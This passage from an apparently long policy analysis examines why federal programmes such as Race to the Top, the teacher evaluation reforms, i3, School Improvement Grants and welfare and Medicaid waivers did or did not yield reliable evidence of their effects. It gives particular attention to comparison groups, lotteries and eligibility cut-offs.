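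Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the winners were 3 points behind in 2003, 2 points behind in 2009 and 1 point behind in 2015. Three assumptions about the earlier years lead to three different conclusions:

| Assumption about the years before the grants | Expected gap in 2015 without the grants | Actual gap in 2015 | Apparent effect of the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners had stopped catching up by 2009 | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point better |
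| Winners were catching up at a steady pace | 1 point | 1 point | None |
| Winners were catching up faster and faster | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point worse |

The evaluators had only four earlier results, with different children taking the test each time, so they could not establish which assumption was right. They fitted a flat line, a straight slope and a curve to the real scores, and the estimated effects differed substantially. They chose not to publish the estimates and reported that the trends could fit a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect. The same was true for reading and eighth-grade mathematics.

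They also considered regression discontinuity, which would compare states just above and below the winning application score. In August 2010, for example, Ohio won with 441 points and New Jersey lost with 438. But there were too few winners for a reliable estimate, the cut-off moved between rounds, and New Jersey won a smaller grant 16 months later. A state could also raise its own score a great deal within months, as Arizona did, from 240 points in the first round to 435 in the second.

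More years of scores would have solved only part of the problem. Lisa Dragoset told Klein (2016, *Race to the Top's Impact on Student Achievement, State Policy Unclear*) that winning states had differed from the others in several ways beforehand, and that other changes at the same time might have affected achievement. Over half the available points rewarded past accomplishments, so the department deliberately chose states that were already reforming. That makes sense for picking reliable partners, but it makes the winners hard to compare with other states.

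It is also unclear how much extra money the winners' schools received. The early winners already spent more per pupil than other states. The gap did not widen much after the awards, possibly because the grants replaced state and local money lost in the recession.

By the time the evaluators published their final report in October 2016, Congress had stopped funding the programme, and a 2015 law had barred the education secretary from using competitive grants to influence states on standards, failing schools or teacher evaluation. Even a clear finding would have come too late for the programme, though states could still have used it.

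### How the incentive removed the comparison group

Race to the Top was effective at spreading reforms because states had to act before they knew whether they would win. This also made the reforms hard to judge, since losing states changed their policies as well as winning ones. Howell writes that all states "appear to have been 'treated'", although to different degrees.

Suppose that enacting every policy on the list would raise a state's average score by 5 points, and that enacting part of the list would produce a proportional gain. On Howell's figures for 2014, the winners would gain 4.4 points and the losing applicants 3.4. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a difference of 1 point, less than a quarter of the winners' actual gain. Detecting an effect a quarter as large generally takes about 16 times as much data, and the number of states is limited. The four states that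 never applied (Alaska, North Dakota, Texas and Vermont) would be a slightly better comparison group, but they also enacted over half of the policies and are hardly typical of the country.

Even a clear result for the whole programme would not have shown which reforms worked. By 2014 the average winner had enacted about 17 or 18 of the 20 policies that Howell followed. To separate the effect of, say, new standards from the effect of lifting limits on charter schools, a researcher needs states that did one without the other, and there were few. Bellwether's *Speed* (2015), a commentary from an education consultancy, complains that states were introducing harder standards, new tests and teacher training while also trying to hold teachers accountable through new evaluation systems. Several states then delayed the evaluations, and opponents called the new systems failures.

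The last round of grants came closer to a useful design because each state had to concentrate on part of its original plan. Of the seven winners in that round, six worked on teachers and principals, two on charter schools and one on failing schools. But seven states are too few for a reliable comparison. In 2013 they were significantly ahead in only one area, and they had already been ahead there in 2007–08.

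If Congress used the same kind of competition to pay states to adopt a list of AI safeguards, it would probably run into the same difficulty. Many states would pass the whole list at about the same time, and those that declined would be unusual. Choosing the winners by lottery would show what the grant money did, but it would show little about the laws if the losers had already passed them in order to compete. To test the laws, the government would have to pay different states to adopt different safeguards, or the same safeguard in different years.

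### Was the programme supposed to produce evidence?

Defenders of Race to the Top can reply that it was never a research project. Third Way's *Ramping Up Race to the Top* gives the program's purpose as spurring state-wide reform through financial incentives, and by that standard it did well. Howell considers it a major achievement for a president with little formal authority over schools, who used a relatively small sum to restart reforms that had stalled in state legislatures.

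The reply is reasonable as a defence of the administration's tactics, but the department wanted changes in state policy to lead to changes in districts and classrooms, and then to better results for pupils. Spreading the reforms first and testing them later, or never, makes sense if there is already good evidence that they work. Dragoset and colleagues reviewed the earlier research and found no conclusive evidence in any of the six areas the competition covered. They knew of no experiments on standards or failing schools, and no studies of any kind on how states' capacity to run reforms affected pupils' results.

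Supporters have also claimed that pupils did better. In 2014 a White House report linked the highest graduation rate in American history to state efforts "inspired in part by Race to the Top", as The Hechinger Report noted. The claim rests only on a before-and-after comparison.

Shavar Jeffries, president of the advocacy group Democrats for Education Reform, made a more specific case in The Hechinger Report ten years after the programme's launch. He called the promoted policies "evidence-based" and pointed out that Tennessee had improved faster on the national test than any other state over the following eight years, with Washington, D.C., close behind. Both had won grants. But so had 17 others among the 50 states and the District. If the grants had done nothing and all 51 had an equal chance of improving fastest, winners would take both top places about 13% of the time. The two results are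 therefore weak evidence for the programme, and weaker still because the department had picked states it expected to do well. Jeffries accepts that not every winner matched them.

The competition did leave data systems that help researchers. It gave 47 points for these systems and encouraged states to make the data available to researchers. By 2013 nearly every state had a system for following pupils' records over time, although a separate federal grant programme had also been paying for these. The competition also encouraged states to give more money or support to teacher-training programmes when evaluations showed they were effective, but no state reported doing so.

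### North Carolina's evaluation of its own grant

North Carolina did more to gather evidence than the competition required. In its application for what became a $400 million grant, the state committed to an independent evaluation, and it hired the Consortium for Education Research and Evaluation–North Carolina, a group of research centres at three of its public universities. By July 2015 the consortium had completed more than 50 reports on 13 initiatives, the last of which was *NC RttT Overall Impact and Implementation Findings*.

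The researchers compared the state's results during the grant with those predicted from its earlier trends. Graduation rates rose by 9.5 percentage points, more than expected, although the rise had begun before the grant. The gap in graduation rates between white pupils and minority pupils fell from 13.9 points to 7.0. Teachers' effectiveness, measured by either principals' ratings or pupils' progress, did not change significantly. Neither did the gaps in test scores between groups of pupils.

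Test scores fell, which the researchers attributed to new exams aligned with the Common Core and a higher standard for passing. Stallings, one of the researchers, told EdNC, a North Carolina education news site, that scores often dip after such changes before they recover. That may well be right, but scores would also have fallen if the reforms had harmed pupils. This shows how changing a test can make a result impossible to interpret.

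On ten national measures, states with grants did about as well as states without them, though they may have improved faster in reading on the national test. North Carolina gained more than other states in reading, eighth-grade mathematics and graduation rates, but its scores on the reading and writing sections of the SAT, a college admissions test, declined.

The evaluation was more useful on how states carried out the reforms. Of the 11 state-level initiatives assessed, nine started within a year of the planned date and eight reached their intended scale. The most successful were usually the simplest. Another state planning a similar programme could use that finding without knowing the effect on test scores.

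North Carolina, though, learned little more about cause and effect than the federal evaluators did. The Consortium for Education Research and Evaluation–North Carolina explains that the state introduced most of the initiatives in a way that left no valid comparison group. Planning the evaluation in advance and paying for dozens of reports could not make up for that. The state would have had to keep some schools, preferably chosen by lottery, out of an initiative for a year or two and explain to their parents why other schools were getting help first.

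## What did the teacher evaluation reforms teach, and when?

The teacher evaluation reforms that Race to the Top promoted had, on average, no measurable effect on pupils' test scores, graduation or college entry. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, D.C., introduced new systems for evaluating teachers, most of which counted pupils' test scores. Because the states started in different years, researchers could compare those that had begun with those that had not. The first national estimate came out in December 2021, six years after Congress dropped the federal requirement behind many of the reforms.

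### What the reforms changed

Before the reforms, principals evaluated teachers infrequently and rated nearly all of them satisfactory. Most of the new systems called for rating teachers every year on a scale with several levels, based on scored classroom observations and a measure of pupils' progress. Schools were meant to use the ratings to make decisions about training and dismissal and, in some states, about bonuses and tenure, the job protection that teachers earn after a probationary period.

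Supporters of the reforms expected pupils to gain in two ways. Some of the weakest teachers would leave and better ones would replace them. Those who stayed would improve, either because of the feedback or because their jobs and pay depended on it.

### Promising results from a few districts

The best-known system was IMPACT, which the D.C. public schools introduced in the 2009–10 school year. It gave each teacher a score from 100 to 400. For most teachers, 75% of the score came from classroom observations, usually five a year, two of them by expert teachers from outside the school. For the minority who taught reading or mathematics in grades four to eight, half the score came from their students' progress on tests. The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175, and those who scored from 175 to 249 had one year to improve or lose their jobs. A score of 350 or more earned a bonus of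 up to $25,000, and a second such score in a row could permanently raise a teacher's salary by up to $27,000 a year.

Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, used these cut-offs in a regression discontinuity study that compared teachers just below 250, who were threatened with dismissal, with those just above. In the system's second year, the threat raised the share of teachers who left by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 20%. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than similar teachers just above the line. The threat had no clear effect in the first year, before the district had dismissed anyone for two low ratings in a row.

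A gain of 12.6 points is about half of what a new teacher in D.C. typically gained over three years. But it is a gain in teachers' ratings, most of which depend on observers, so it does not show directly that pupils learned more. It also does not measure the effect of the whole system. The What Works Clearinghouse, the federal service that checks education research, concluded in its *WWC Review of the Report "Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance"* (2014) that the paper did not meet its standards, because Dee and Wyckoff had not reported enough for reviewers to check that the teachers on each side of the line were still comparable. However, later evidence supports the finding. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) found that dismissal threats still led low-rated teachers to leave or improve after the district had raised its standards and reduced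 the weight of test scores.

Results elsewhere varied. In Cincinnati, expert teachers and principals observed their colleagues and gave them feedback, with few formal consequences. Pupils of the teachers they had evaluated gained about 0.1 standard deviations (SD) more in mathematics than other pupils, but no more in reading. An SD measures the spread of pupils' scores, which lets researchers compare effects across tests. In Chicago, a new system raised reading scores in schools that tried it first but had no effect in schools that joined a year later. The Gates Foundation's programme, which spent $575 million on better evaluation in three districts and four charter school networks, left test scores and graduation rates largely unchanged after five years.

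### Most states acted before the results came in

In their October 2013 paper, Dee and Wyckoff wrote that there was "as yet little evidence" on whether the new systems improved teaching. By then most states had already committed themselves, so D.C.'s results came too late to have persuaded them. The National Council on Teacher Quality, which favours such systems, counted 35 states in September 2013 that required pupils' achievement to be a significant factor in evaluations (*State of the States*, 2013).

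Federal money and the waivers better explain how quickly states adopted the reforms. The number of states using pupils' progress to judge teachers rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 at the end of 2015, according to Education Week (2017). Bellwether's *For Good Measure* (2016) concluded that the pace of change had exceeded the field's technical knowledge and capacity.

### How researchers got a national answer

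Teacher evaluation was easier to study than Race to the Top as a whole, because states put their laws into practice at different speeds. Tennessee was early, while Nevada passed a law in 2011 and took years to start using the test data. Researchers could use the slower states as a comparison group.

Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues released the first estimate in *The Effect of Teacher Evaluation on Achievement and Attainment* (2021) and revised it in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023). They counted a state as reformed from the first year all its districts had to use the new system. States started between 2012 and 2017, with the most, 13, starting in 2014. California, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, Vermont and Wyoming never did.

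They also needed comparable test scores, but each state sets its own tests. The Stanford Education Data Archive uses the national assessment to put state results on a common scale. It covers grades three to eight in nearly every school district, and gave the researchers about 460,000 results in mathematics and 490,000 in English from 2009 to 2018, each for one grade in one district in one year. They analysed these scores with difference-in-differences.

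The ranges in the table follow from the estimates and standard errors in the 2023 paper. An effect outside these ranges would be hard to reconcile with the data.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics scores | −0.008 SD | −0.031 to +0.015 |
| English scores | −0.010 SD | −0.029 to +0.009 |
| High school diploma by 18 | +0.0 percentage points | −1.4 to +1.4 |
| Any college by 22 | +0.2 percentage points | −0.9 to +1.4 |

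The reforms did not raise average scores by more than 0.015 standard deviations (SD) in mathematics or 0.009 SD in English. In the journal version, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025) put the upper limits on the gains at 0.017 SD for test scores and 1.2 percentage points for graduation and college entry. The college result is the weakest, because the 22-year-olds in the data had spent at most three school years under the new systems.

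### What an effect of 0.015 SD means

A gain of 0.015 SD would move a pupil from ahead of 50% of pupils to ahead of 50.6%. Cincinnati's gain in mathematics was almost seven times as large. As a teacher gains three years of experience, their pupils' scores typically improve by about 0.07 SD, nearly five times the 0.015 SD gain.

Reformers had expected larger effects. In one simulation, replacing the lowest-rated 20% of second-year teachers with average new ones raised pupils' scores by 0.018 SD. That effect is just outside the range for mathematics and well outside it for English. The new systems were also expensive. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate that schools spend about $2 billion a year evaluating teachers, and the work can take a principal up to 19 days a year.

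The study was large enough to rule out most of the gains reformers had hoped for, but not a small loss of up to about 0.03 SD.

The limit of 0.015 SD applies to the average over all the years after a reform. By the fifth school year under a new system, the data are thinner, so the researchers can rule out only gains above 0.04 SD. Matthew Di Carlo notes in the Shanker Blog's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire* that about three-quarters of the states had four or fewer years of results after the reform. He calls the study an important checkpoint but thinks it is too early for a final judgement. A slow-building benefit is still possible, though the estimates for later years show no sign of one.

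### Does the result survive other methods?

Bleiberg and colleagues checked their result in several ways. Before the reforms, scores in adopting states had followed much the same path as scores elsewhere. Two newer methods for studying policies that start in different years gave similar results, as did a model that allowed each state its own long-term trend.

Other reforms were a more serious concern because 17 states also changed their tenure rules between 2011 and 2014 and most were introducing the Common Core. The researchers adjusted for 19 other policies, and the estimates barely changed.

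They also repeated the analysis with the national assessment itself, which has no consequences for teachers, so schools have no reason to inflate the scores. Before they adjusted for differences between pupils and districts, mathematics scores appeared to fall by 0.063 SD after the reforms. After the adjustment, the fall was 0.024 SD and no longer statistically significant. The adjustment therefore affects whether the reforms appear to have done slight harm or none, but neither estimate shows a gain.

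The weakest part of the study is the comparison group. By the end, only California and five much smaller states had no reform, and they are hardly typical of the country. D.C., the most famous success, does not count towards the main test-score estimate because the Stanford data begin too late to show how its pupils did before IMPACT.

### Did the reforms work in some states?

An average effect of zero could mean the reforms did nothing anywhere, or that gains in some states cancelled out losses in others. The Hechinger Report, covering the 2021 version of the study, reported that the systems worked very well in half a dozen states and performance fell in another half dozen.

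He may be right, but chance could produce the same picture. A state's test scores also move because of budget cuts, new tests or a different mix of pupils. If these typically shift a state's estimate by a certain amount, about one state in six will land more than that amount above the true value, and one in six more than that amount below it. If the reform did nothing in any of the 44 states, about seven would still seem to gain and about seven to lose. Under a stricter cut-off, the usual 5% significance level, only about one state would falsely seem to gain and one to lose, so half a dozen of each would be hard to attribute to chance. The Hechinger Report does not give the cut-off behind its count.

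Researchers can learn more by checking whether the apparent successes share a feature recorded independently of the results. Bleiberg and colleagues counted how many of ten recommended features each state required, such as regular observations, written feedback and bonuses. States that required seven or more had no clear gains, although the data could rule out only those above about 0.04 SD. In states that required two, English scores seem to have fallen by about 0.04 SD.

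The paper's appendix reports that the reforms did better in the 16 states that required most of the features for measuring teaching accurately, such as several observations and pupil surveys. Their effects there were 0.04 SD higher in mathematics and 0.05 SD higher in English than in other adopting states, which implies net gains of about 0.02 and 0.03 SD. But the researchers tried several ways of grouping the states, so one group could have looked better by luck, and the result is best treated as a hypothesis for another study.

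Bleiberg and colleagues also looked at six systems that NCTQ had held up as models in its 2018 report *Making a Difference*: D.C., Dallas, Denver, Newark, New Mexico and Tennessee. After the reforms, scores in these places rose by about 0.09 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in English relative to other places. Because NCTQ had picked places that could already report good results, gains would be expected whether or not the reforms caused them. Bleiberg and colleagues therefore treat these figures as a description, not as an effect of the reforms.

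One state's gains can be hard to interpret, as in Tennessee. Guthrie, Hernández and Grissom (2023) reviewed several years of research on the state's teacher evaluation system and found the evidence consistent with evaluation having helped pupils, but they could not rule out that other policies of the same period had contributed.

### Why the pilots did not scale up

Bleiberg and colleagues offer five explanations for why a reform that seemed to work in a few districts failed nationally. They test parts of two with their own data, and for the rest they rely mainly on other people's surveys and case studies.

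The first is political opposition. Some states made changes on paper to compete for federal money and did little in practice. Teachers' unions challenged the systems in more than a dozen states and succeeded in limiting them.

Decentralisation made half-hearted compliance easier. Federal officials could persuade a legislature to pass a law, but the law could change lessons only if it first changed what districts and principals did. Under the new systems, schools nationally rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory, while D.C. placed 15% in its two lowest categories in 2011–12. The national study therefore measures what happened when states required new evaluations, which may differ greatly from what would have happened if every district had followed D.C. Matthew Springer, one of the researchers, told the UNC School of Education's *Study* that he mainly suspects poor design and implementation.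 The comparison of design features partly tests this, but it covers only what states wrote into their rules.

Capacity was the third problem. D.C. paid outside experts to do some of its observations, but most districts left the job to principals, many of whom could not give useful feedback on every subject and grade. About a third of districts changed their plans because they lacked money or staff. However, 76% of district leaders told federal auditors that they had carried out their reforms with moderate or high quality. Because they were judging their own work, this is weak evidence against a general breakdown.

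The researchers' fourth explanation is that the early successes came from unusual places. In D.C. and New York City, mayors controlled the schools. A district can also replace weak teachers only if better ones are available, and Bleiberg told The Hechinger Report that the reforms worked best in large cities surrounded by suburbs they could hire from. The supply of replacements may matter where districts removed many teachers, as D.C. did, but it can't explain much elsewhere, because few districts dismissed anyone for poor ratings.

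The last explanation is that teachers took on more risk without more pay, and the researchers had their own data on this. They used national surveys of about 150,000 teachers from 2003 to 2015 and compared states in the same way as before. The reforms reduced the shares of teachers who felt secure in their jobs, were content with their pay and were strongly satisfied with their work. Average salaries did not rise to compensate. The findings show that teachers disliked these terms, but not that higher pay would have made the systems work.

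These explanations overlap, and the study doesn't show which mattered most. All five concern the difference between a willing district with money and attention and the ordinary districts across a state. A state that required an AI tutor in every classroom after one successful district trial would face the same difference.

### Twelve years from reform to answer

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | D.C. starts its system, and 15 states use pupils' progress to judge teachers |
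| 2012–2017 | 44 states start new systems, 13 of them in 2014 |
| October 2013 | First results on the D.C. system |
| December 2015 | Congress drops the federal condition, and 43 states use pupils' progress |
| 2018 | Last test scores in the national study |
| December 2021 | First national estimate |
| 2025 | Publication in a journal |

The busiest year for adoption came five years after the start in D.C. Pupils then took tests under the new systems for four years, and the first paper appeared three years after the last of those tests. Better planning could have shortened the final three years, since researchers can prepare their analysis before the scores arrive. The four years of testing are harder to shorten, because a reform needs time to affect pupils.

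The December 2015 law removed the federal waivers' condition that states judge teachers largely on test scores. Education Week (2016) reported that states then went in different directions, and that a number were soon moving away from test scores. NCTQ, which regretted the trend, described it in *States Bid Hasty Retreat from Their Own Attempts to Overhaul Educator Evaluation*. Many states therefore adopted the policy and retreated from it before anyone had a national estimate of its effects.

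Late evidence on teacher evaluation was still somewhat useful because the basic question of how to judge a teacher had hardly changed in twelve years. If a state waited that long to find out whether a rule about AI tutors worked, it would learn about products that nobody used any more.

### Who could still use the answer?

States remain split on whether teacher evaluations must include pupils' progress, with 29 requiring it and 21 not, according to a recent count by NCTQ. Legislators in either group could use the national result, which gives little reason to expect that a requirement alone will raise scores. It is weaker evidence against an intensive system like D.C.'s.

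People who already hold a view can take different lessons from the evidence. NCTQ's *State of the States 2022* (2022) emphasised the six model systems and what they had in common. Springer worries that states abandoning the systems will also lose the feedback teachers get after observations, which he considers one of the most valuable parts. Di Carlo would build on feedback first and add rewards and penalties later, if at all. Districts thinking of copying D.C.'s system can also consider *Learning from teacher evaluations that work* (Blazar, 2025), which found that the system improved performance overall but had unequal results for teachers of different races and levels of experience. D.C. has since reduced the racial gaps by revising its incentives, but has not closed them.

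Texas is trying something close to what Bleiberg and colleagues found missing. Since 2019 it has paid a supplement to teachers who earn one of three quality ratings, with more money for those in poor or rural schools. The supplement follows teachers who change schools. Massey (2026), in *Incentives, Credentials, and the Limits of Teacher Sorting*, uses the programme's staggered introduction to study how it affects where teachers choose to work. Texas designed the programme two years before the first national estimate appeared, so it could not have learned from it. Other states considering higher pay for highly rated teachers can learn from both studies.

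## Which federal programmes got reliable evidence from states?

Race to the Top's evaluators had to look for a comparison group after the states had already acted. Several other federal programmes had one from the start and produced more reliable evidence. The best came from the welfare waivers of the 1980s and 1990s, which usually required states to pick families at random to stay under the old rules, and from Investing in Innovation (i3), a fund that required every grant recipient to pay for an independent evaluation. Medicaid waivers involved far more money and also required evaluations, but researchers learned much less from them. In all these programmes, the evidence came mostly from comparing schools, pupils or families, and hardly at all from comparing states.

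### Investing in Innovation

The 2009 stimulus law created both Race to the Top and the i3 fund. Between 2010 and 2016 the Education Department awarded 172 i3 grants, totalling $1.4 billion, to universities, school districts and non-profit organisations. State governments did not receive them, so we can learn more from i3 about how to fund good evaluations than about how states behave.

The size of a grant depended on how much evidence an applicant already had. Someone with an unproven idea could apply for a Development grant to test it in a few places. Validation grants paid for larger tests of ideas with some evidence, and Scale-up grants paid for tests on a national scale. Two-thirds of the grants were for Development, but 73% of the money went to Validation and Scale-up grants.

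*Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 148 evaluations that were complete by August 2021. The last column of the table shows how many found at least one statistically significant gain for pupils and no significant harm.

| Type of grant | Grants awarded | Evaluations reviewed | Found gains |
|---|---|---|---|
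| Development | 115 | 99 | 15 (15%) |
| Validation | 46 | 40 | 19 (48%) |
| Scale-up | 11 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| All | 172 | 148 | 39 (26%) |

Of the 148 evaluations, 112 (76%) met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, compared with 42% of the other studies the Clearinghouse has rated. Thirty-seven earned its top rating, which it reserves for well-run randomised trials.

To get this quality, the department required applicants for the two larger grants to propose evaluations that could meet the standards, and from 2015 it gave Development applicants extra points for doing so. It also spent $25 million on experts who advised the evaluators, usually in about nine calls a year. Of the 21 Development grantees whose first proposed designs could not have met the standards, 14 switched to designs that could. All but one of the evaluators who received this advice registered their plans in advance,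 which made it harder to drop an unwelcome result or search for a better one. The department never tested how much the advice contributed, and many of the other studies the Clearinghouse has rated had no such funding.

Every Validation and Scale-up grant went to an idea that already had favourable evidence from elsewhere, yet 25 of those 49 evaluations did not find a clear gain. Some may have been too small to detect one, and a few fell short of the standards. But a state that copies a policy because it worked in a neighbouring state can probably expect similar or worse odds, since most state policies start with weaker evidence than these grants did.

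i3 was less good at explaining why some ideas worked. Goodson and colleagues looked for features that the successful strategies shared, such as coaching for teachers or a new curriculum, and found no clear pattern. Nearly every grantee had combined several activities in its own way, so there were too many combinations for 148 evaluations to separate. About two-thirds of the Scale-up grantees also left many of the participating schools, teachers or pupils out of their evaluations, often without explaining why, so it is unclear whether the results describe the strategies at full scale.

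### School Improvement Grants

School Improvement Grants paid for drastic changes in the weakest schools. The stimulus law put $3 billion into them, and a school could receive up to $2 million a year for three years. In return, its district had to choose one of four models:

- close the school and move the pupils to better ones;
- hand it to a charter or other outside operator;
- replace the principal and at least half the staff;
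- replace the principal, evaluate teachers partly on pupils' progress and make a long list of other changes.

States applied federal criteria, based largely on test scores and graduation rates, to decide which schools were eligible for School Improvement Grants. The criteria created a cut-off, so researchers could use regression discontinuity even though no one had planned an experiment. *School Improvement Grants* (Dragoset, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) compared 190 eligible schools with 270 that had missed the cut-off.

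By the third year the grants had raised mathematics scores by an estimated 0.01 SD and reading scores by 0.08 SD, and lowered high school graduation by 5 percentage points. College entry fell by an estimated 11 points in the first year and rose by 2 points in the second. None of these estimates was statistically significant. But a real fall of 11 points would have been very serious, and the study was too imprecise to distinguish one from chance, so it can't show that the grants had no effect. The later national study of teacher evaluation was far more precise.

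The grants may also have changed school practices less than they appeared to. In spring 2013, schools using one of the four models reported using 22.8 of the 35 practices the programme promoted, and the other schools in the study reported using 20.3. Race to the Top included many of the same practices, so schools without a grant were often adopting them anyway.

Like any result from a cut-off, this one covers only schools near the eligibility line. The study also overrepresented urban schools, which made up 88% of its schools using a grant-funded model, compared with 58% of such schools nationally.

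Studies of single states using the same kind of cut-off were more positive. *School Improvement Grants in Ohio* (2018) found gains of up to 0.20 SD in both reading and mathematics in the second year after the state identified the schools. Dee's *School Turnarounds* used two cut-offs in California, where a school had priority only if its scores were very low and it had made little progress. Schools improved significantly at the score cut-off but not at the progress cut-off, a difference that would not show in a national average. Ohio may have run its programme better than other states, but a single state's estimate is also more exposed to chance, and the available studies can't show which explanation is right.

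### School waivers in four states

From 2011, federal waivers excused states from parts of a school law called No Child Left Behind, and this created similar cutoffs in many more states. Among other conditions, states had to identify and intervene in "Focus schools", which contributed most to achievement gaps between groups of pupils, and "Priority schools", which had the lowest results overall.

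Researchers then used the states' own cutoffs to estimate the effects of the reforms, which differed widely between states. In Kentucky, regression discontinuity estimates showed that the Focus reforms raised the share of pupils proficient in mathematics by 17% and in reading by 9%. (These are relative increases, so a 17% rise from a rate of 30% would be about 5 percentage points.) In Louisiana, *School Performance, Accountability and Waiver Reforms* (Dee and Dizon-Ross, 2017) found no measurable effect on schools' performance in any of three years, although the state had tied its reforms to new letter grades for schools, which should have increased the pressure. *The Rhode to Turnaround* (Dougherty and Weiner, 2019) found no improvement in Rhode Island's lowest-rated schools either. In Michigan, the Focus label raised mathematics scores for pupils at all achievement levels where schools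 had to compete for pupils, but only for low achievers where they did not.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the states ran different policies under the same federal name. Louisiana concentrated on assessing each school's needs and matching technical help to them. Kentucky judged its schools on one combined group of disadvantaged pupils instead of many small ones, which may have encouraged schools to change their teaching generally instead of working on one group at a time. States also set their cutoffs in different places, so the schools near them differed, and researchers did not always use the same measure of success.

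Any of these differences could explain why Kentucky did better than Louisiana. With four states and more than four differences, nobody can tell which one mattered. The Education Department could have learned more by asking several states to rank schools by the same formula and vary only the help that schools received. It let states choose both, which respected their judgment but left researchers with results they could not combine.

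### Welfare waivers

Federal officials required a comparison group before they let a state begin a welfare experiment. The federal government paid at least half of what each state spent under federal rules on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families. Section 1115 of the Social Security Act let the federal health secretary waive those rules for an experiment. From 1987 the Reagan administration encouraged states to apply for waivers, and the next two administrations continued the policy. By 1996 more than 40 states had waivers, which they used to require work, let families keep more of their earnings, limit how long a family could receive benefits, or combine several of these changes.

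Federal officials had a financial reason to insist on good evidence. The federal share had no ceiling, so a generous or badly run experiment would have cost the federal government more. A state therefore had to show that its waiver was cost-neutral, and the most convincing way was to keep a randomly chosen group of families under the old rules.

Suppose a state moves 10,000 families to new rules and keeps 1,000, chosen at random, under the old ones. Over a year, it pays an average of $5,000 to each family under the new rules and $4,800 to each family under the old ones. The new rules therefore cost an extra $200 a family, or $2 million in total, and the state must cover the federal share of that. A recession would push up spending in both groups, so the comparison would still be fair.

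A forecast gives no such protection. If officials had predicted spending of $5,300 a family because they expected a recession that never came, the same state would have appeared to save $3 million. So budget officials needed the same control group for their accounts that researchers needed to measure effects on work, income and children.

States often disliked the arrangement because it meant treating similar families differently, and because governors who had promised to end the old system had to keep part of it running. But MDRC, a non-profit research organisation, had already shown in trials of state job programmes in the early 1980s that random assignment was practical.

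These and later trials found that requiring welfare recipients to look for work or join a job programme usually raised employment and earnings modestly and often saved public money. The best-known results came from California's job programme. Over three years, single parents in six counties earned 22% more than the control group and received 6% less in welfare. In one of those counties, Riverside, where staff pressed people to take a job quickly, they earned 49% more and received 15% less.

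Minnesota tested its waiver on three groups. One stayed under the old rules, another could keep more of its benefits while working, and the last had the same incentive plus a requirement to take part in job services. The state could therefore separate the effect of the incentive from that of the requirement. Among single parents who had been on welfare for a long time, the full package raised employment by about a third. The incentive alone also raised employment, mostly part-time, and adding the requirement increased full-time work and earnings. Most states tested their packages as a whole and learned only the combined effect. In some places, publicity about reform led families in the control group to think the new rules applied to them, which probably made the measured effects too small.

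Congress used part of this evidence in 1996, when it replaced the old benefit with fixed grants to states, required more recipients to work and set a five-year limit on federally funded benefits. Many trials had tested work requirements, but none had yet reported how families fared after a time limit ended their benefits. The final results of trials in Florida and Connecticut, which had shorter limits, appeared in 2000 and 2002. In Connecticut, the new rules raised families' incomes at first, but the gain disappeared after families began to reach the limit.

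The 1996 law also removed the reason for random assignment. Each state now received a fixed grant, so it paid for any overspending itself, and it no longer needed a waiver to change most of its rules. Congress provided money to finish some of the existing trials but did not require new ones.

### Medicaid waivers

States can also get section 1115 waivers for Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and these waivers have the same legal purpose of testing something. By November 2016, 37 states had one. The experiments accounted for $109 billion of federal spending in the 2015 financial year, about a third of all federal Medicaid spending. In ten states, the share was at least three-quarters. Approval typically lasted five years and could be renewed repeatedly, so some states had run parts of Medicaid as "experiments" for decades.

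The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined eight states that accounted for nearly half of this spending. GAO's *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018) describes evaluations with weak or missing comparison groups, incomplete results and late reports. A contractor hired by the federal Medicaid agency had raised concerns about the comparison groups in Arkansas, California, Indiana and Maryland.

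Several evaluations of Medicaid waivers did not address the question that had justified the waiver. Arkansas used Medicaid money to buy private insurance for more than 200,000 people, partly because it expected this to prevent gaps in cover when incomes changed, but its evaluation contained no data on such gaps. Massachusetts could pay seven hospitals up to $690 million in total for improving care and reducing costs. Five years after approval, its report listed the hospitals' projects but gave no evidence of their effects.

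Deadlines were the other problem, because the final report was due after a waiver expired and each renewal postponed it. This happened in all seven states that had completed a cycle. Maryland's final report for a waiver that began in 2013 became due in June 2023. Arizona received a five-year renewal in 2016 and submitted its interim evaluation a month later, although the rules called for it about a year earlier.

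State officials told GAO that it was hard to separate a waiver's effects from other changes in health care, and that they lacked money and staff. The first explanation is fair, though a control group removes that difficulty. A lack of money and staff is harder to accept as an explanation for programmes this large. New York's evaluation of one programme cost $3.9 million, about 0.03% of the $12.8 billion the programme could spend.

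Medicaid waivers also had to be cost-neutral, but officials judged this mainly against a projection of what the state would have spent without the waiver. A state therefore didn't need a control group to get its money, and the budget officials who had most strongly supported random assignment in welfare had much less reason to demand it.

The federal agency also had trouble with its own evaluations. In 2014 it started a five-year, $8.3 million study of four kinds of waiver across several states, its first such evaluation in more than a decade. Delays in getting data from the states forced it to reduce the study considerably, and it had no policy on publishing the results.

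The agency has since fixed part of this. According to GAO, by 2020 the agency had written procedures that require a final report after every cycle, whether or not it renews the waiver, and a policy on publishing its own findings. In February 2025 it still had no written criteria for when a state may do a less rigorous evaluation.

### What the successful programmes had in common

Some of these programmes produced better evidence than others, though all except the school waivers had a formal evaluation. The timing of the evaluation requirement explains more of the difference than the requirement itself. i3 applicants had to commit to an independent evaluation before they got any money, and a welfare waiver usually came with a control group. A state with a Medicaid waiver submitted its evaluation design after approval, when the federal agency had given up most of its leverage.

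Evidence was also more reliable when the way a programme distributed its money or rules created a comparison group. Welfare programmes used lotteries, and school programmes used eligibility cutoffs. Lotteries are better because the result covers everyone in the draw, but cutoffs need nobody's permission, and states routinely set them for other reasons.

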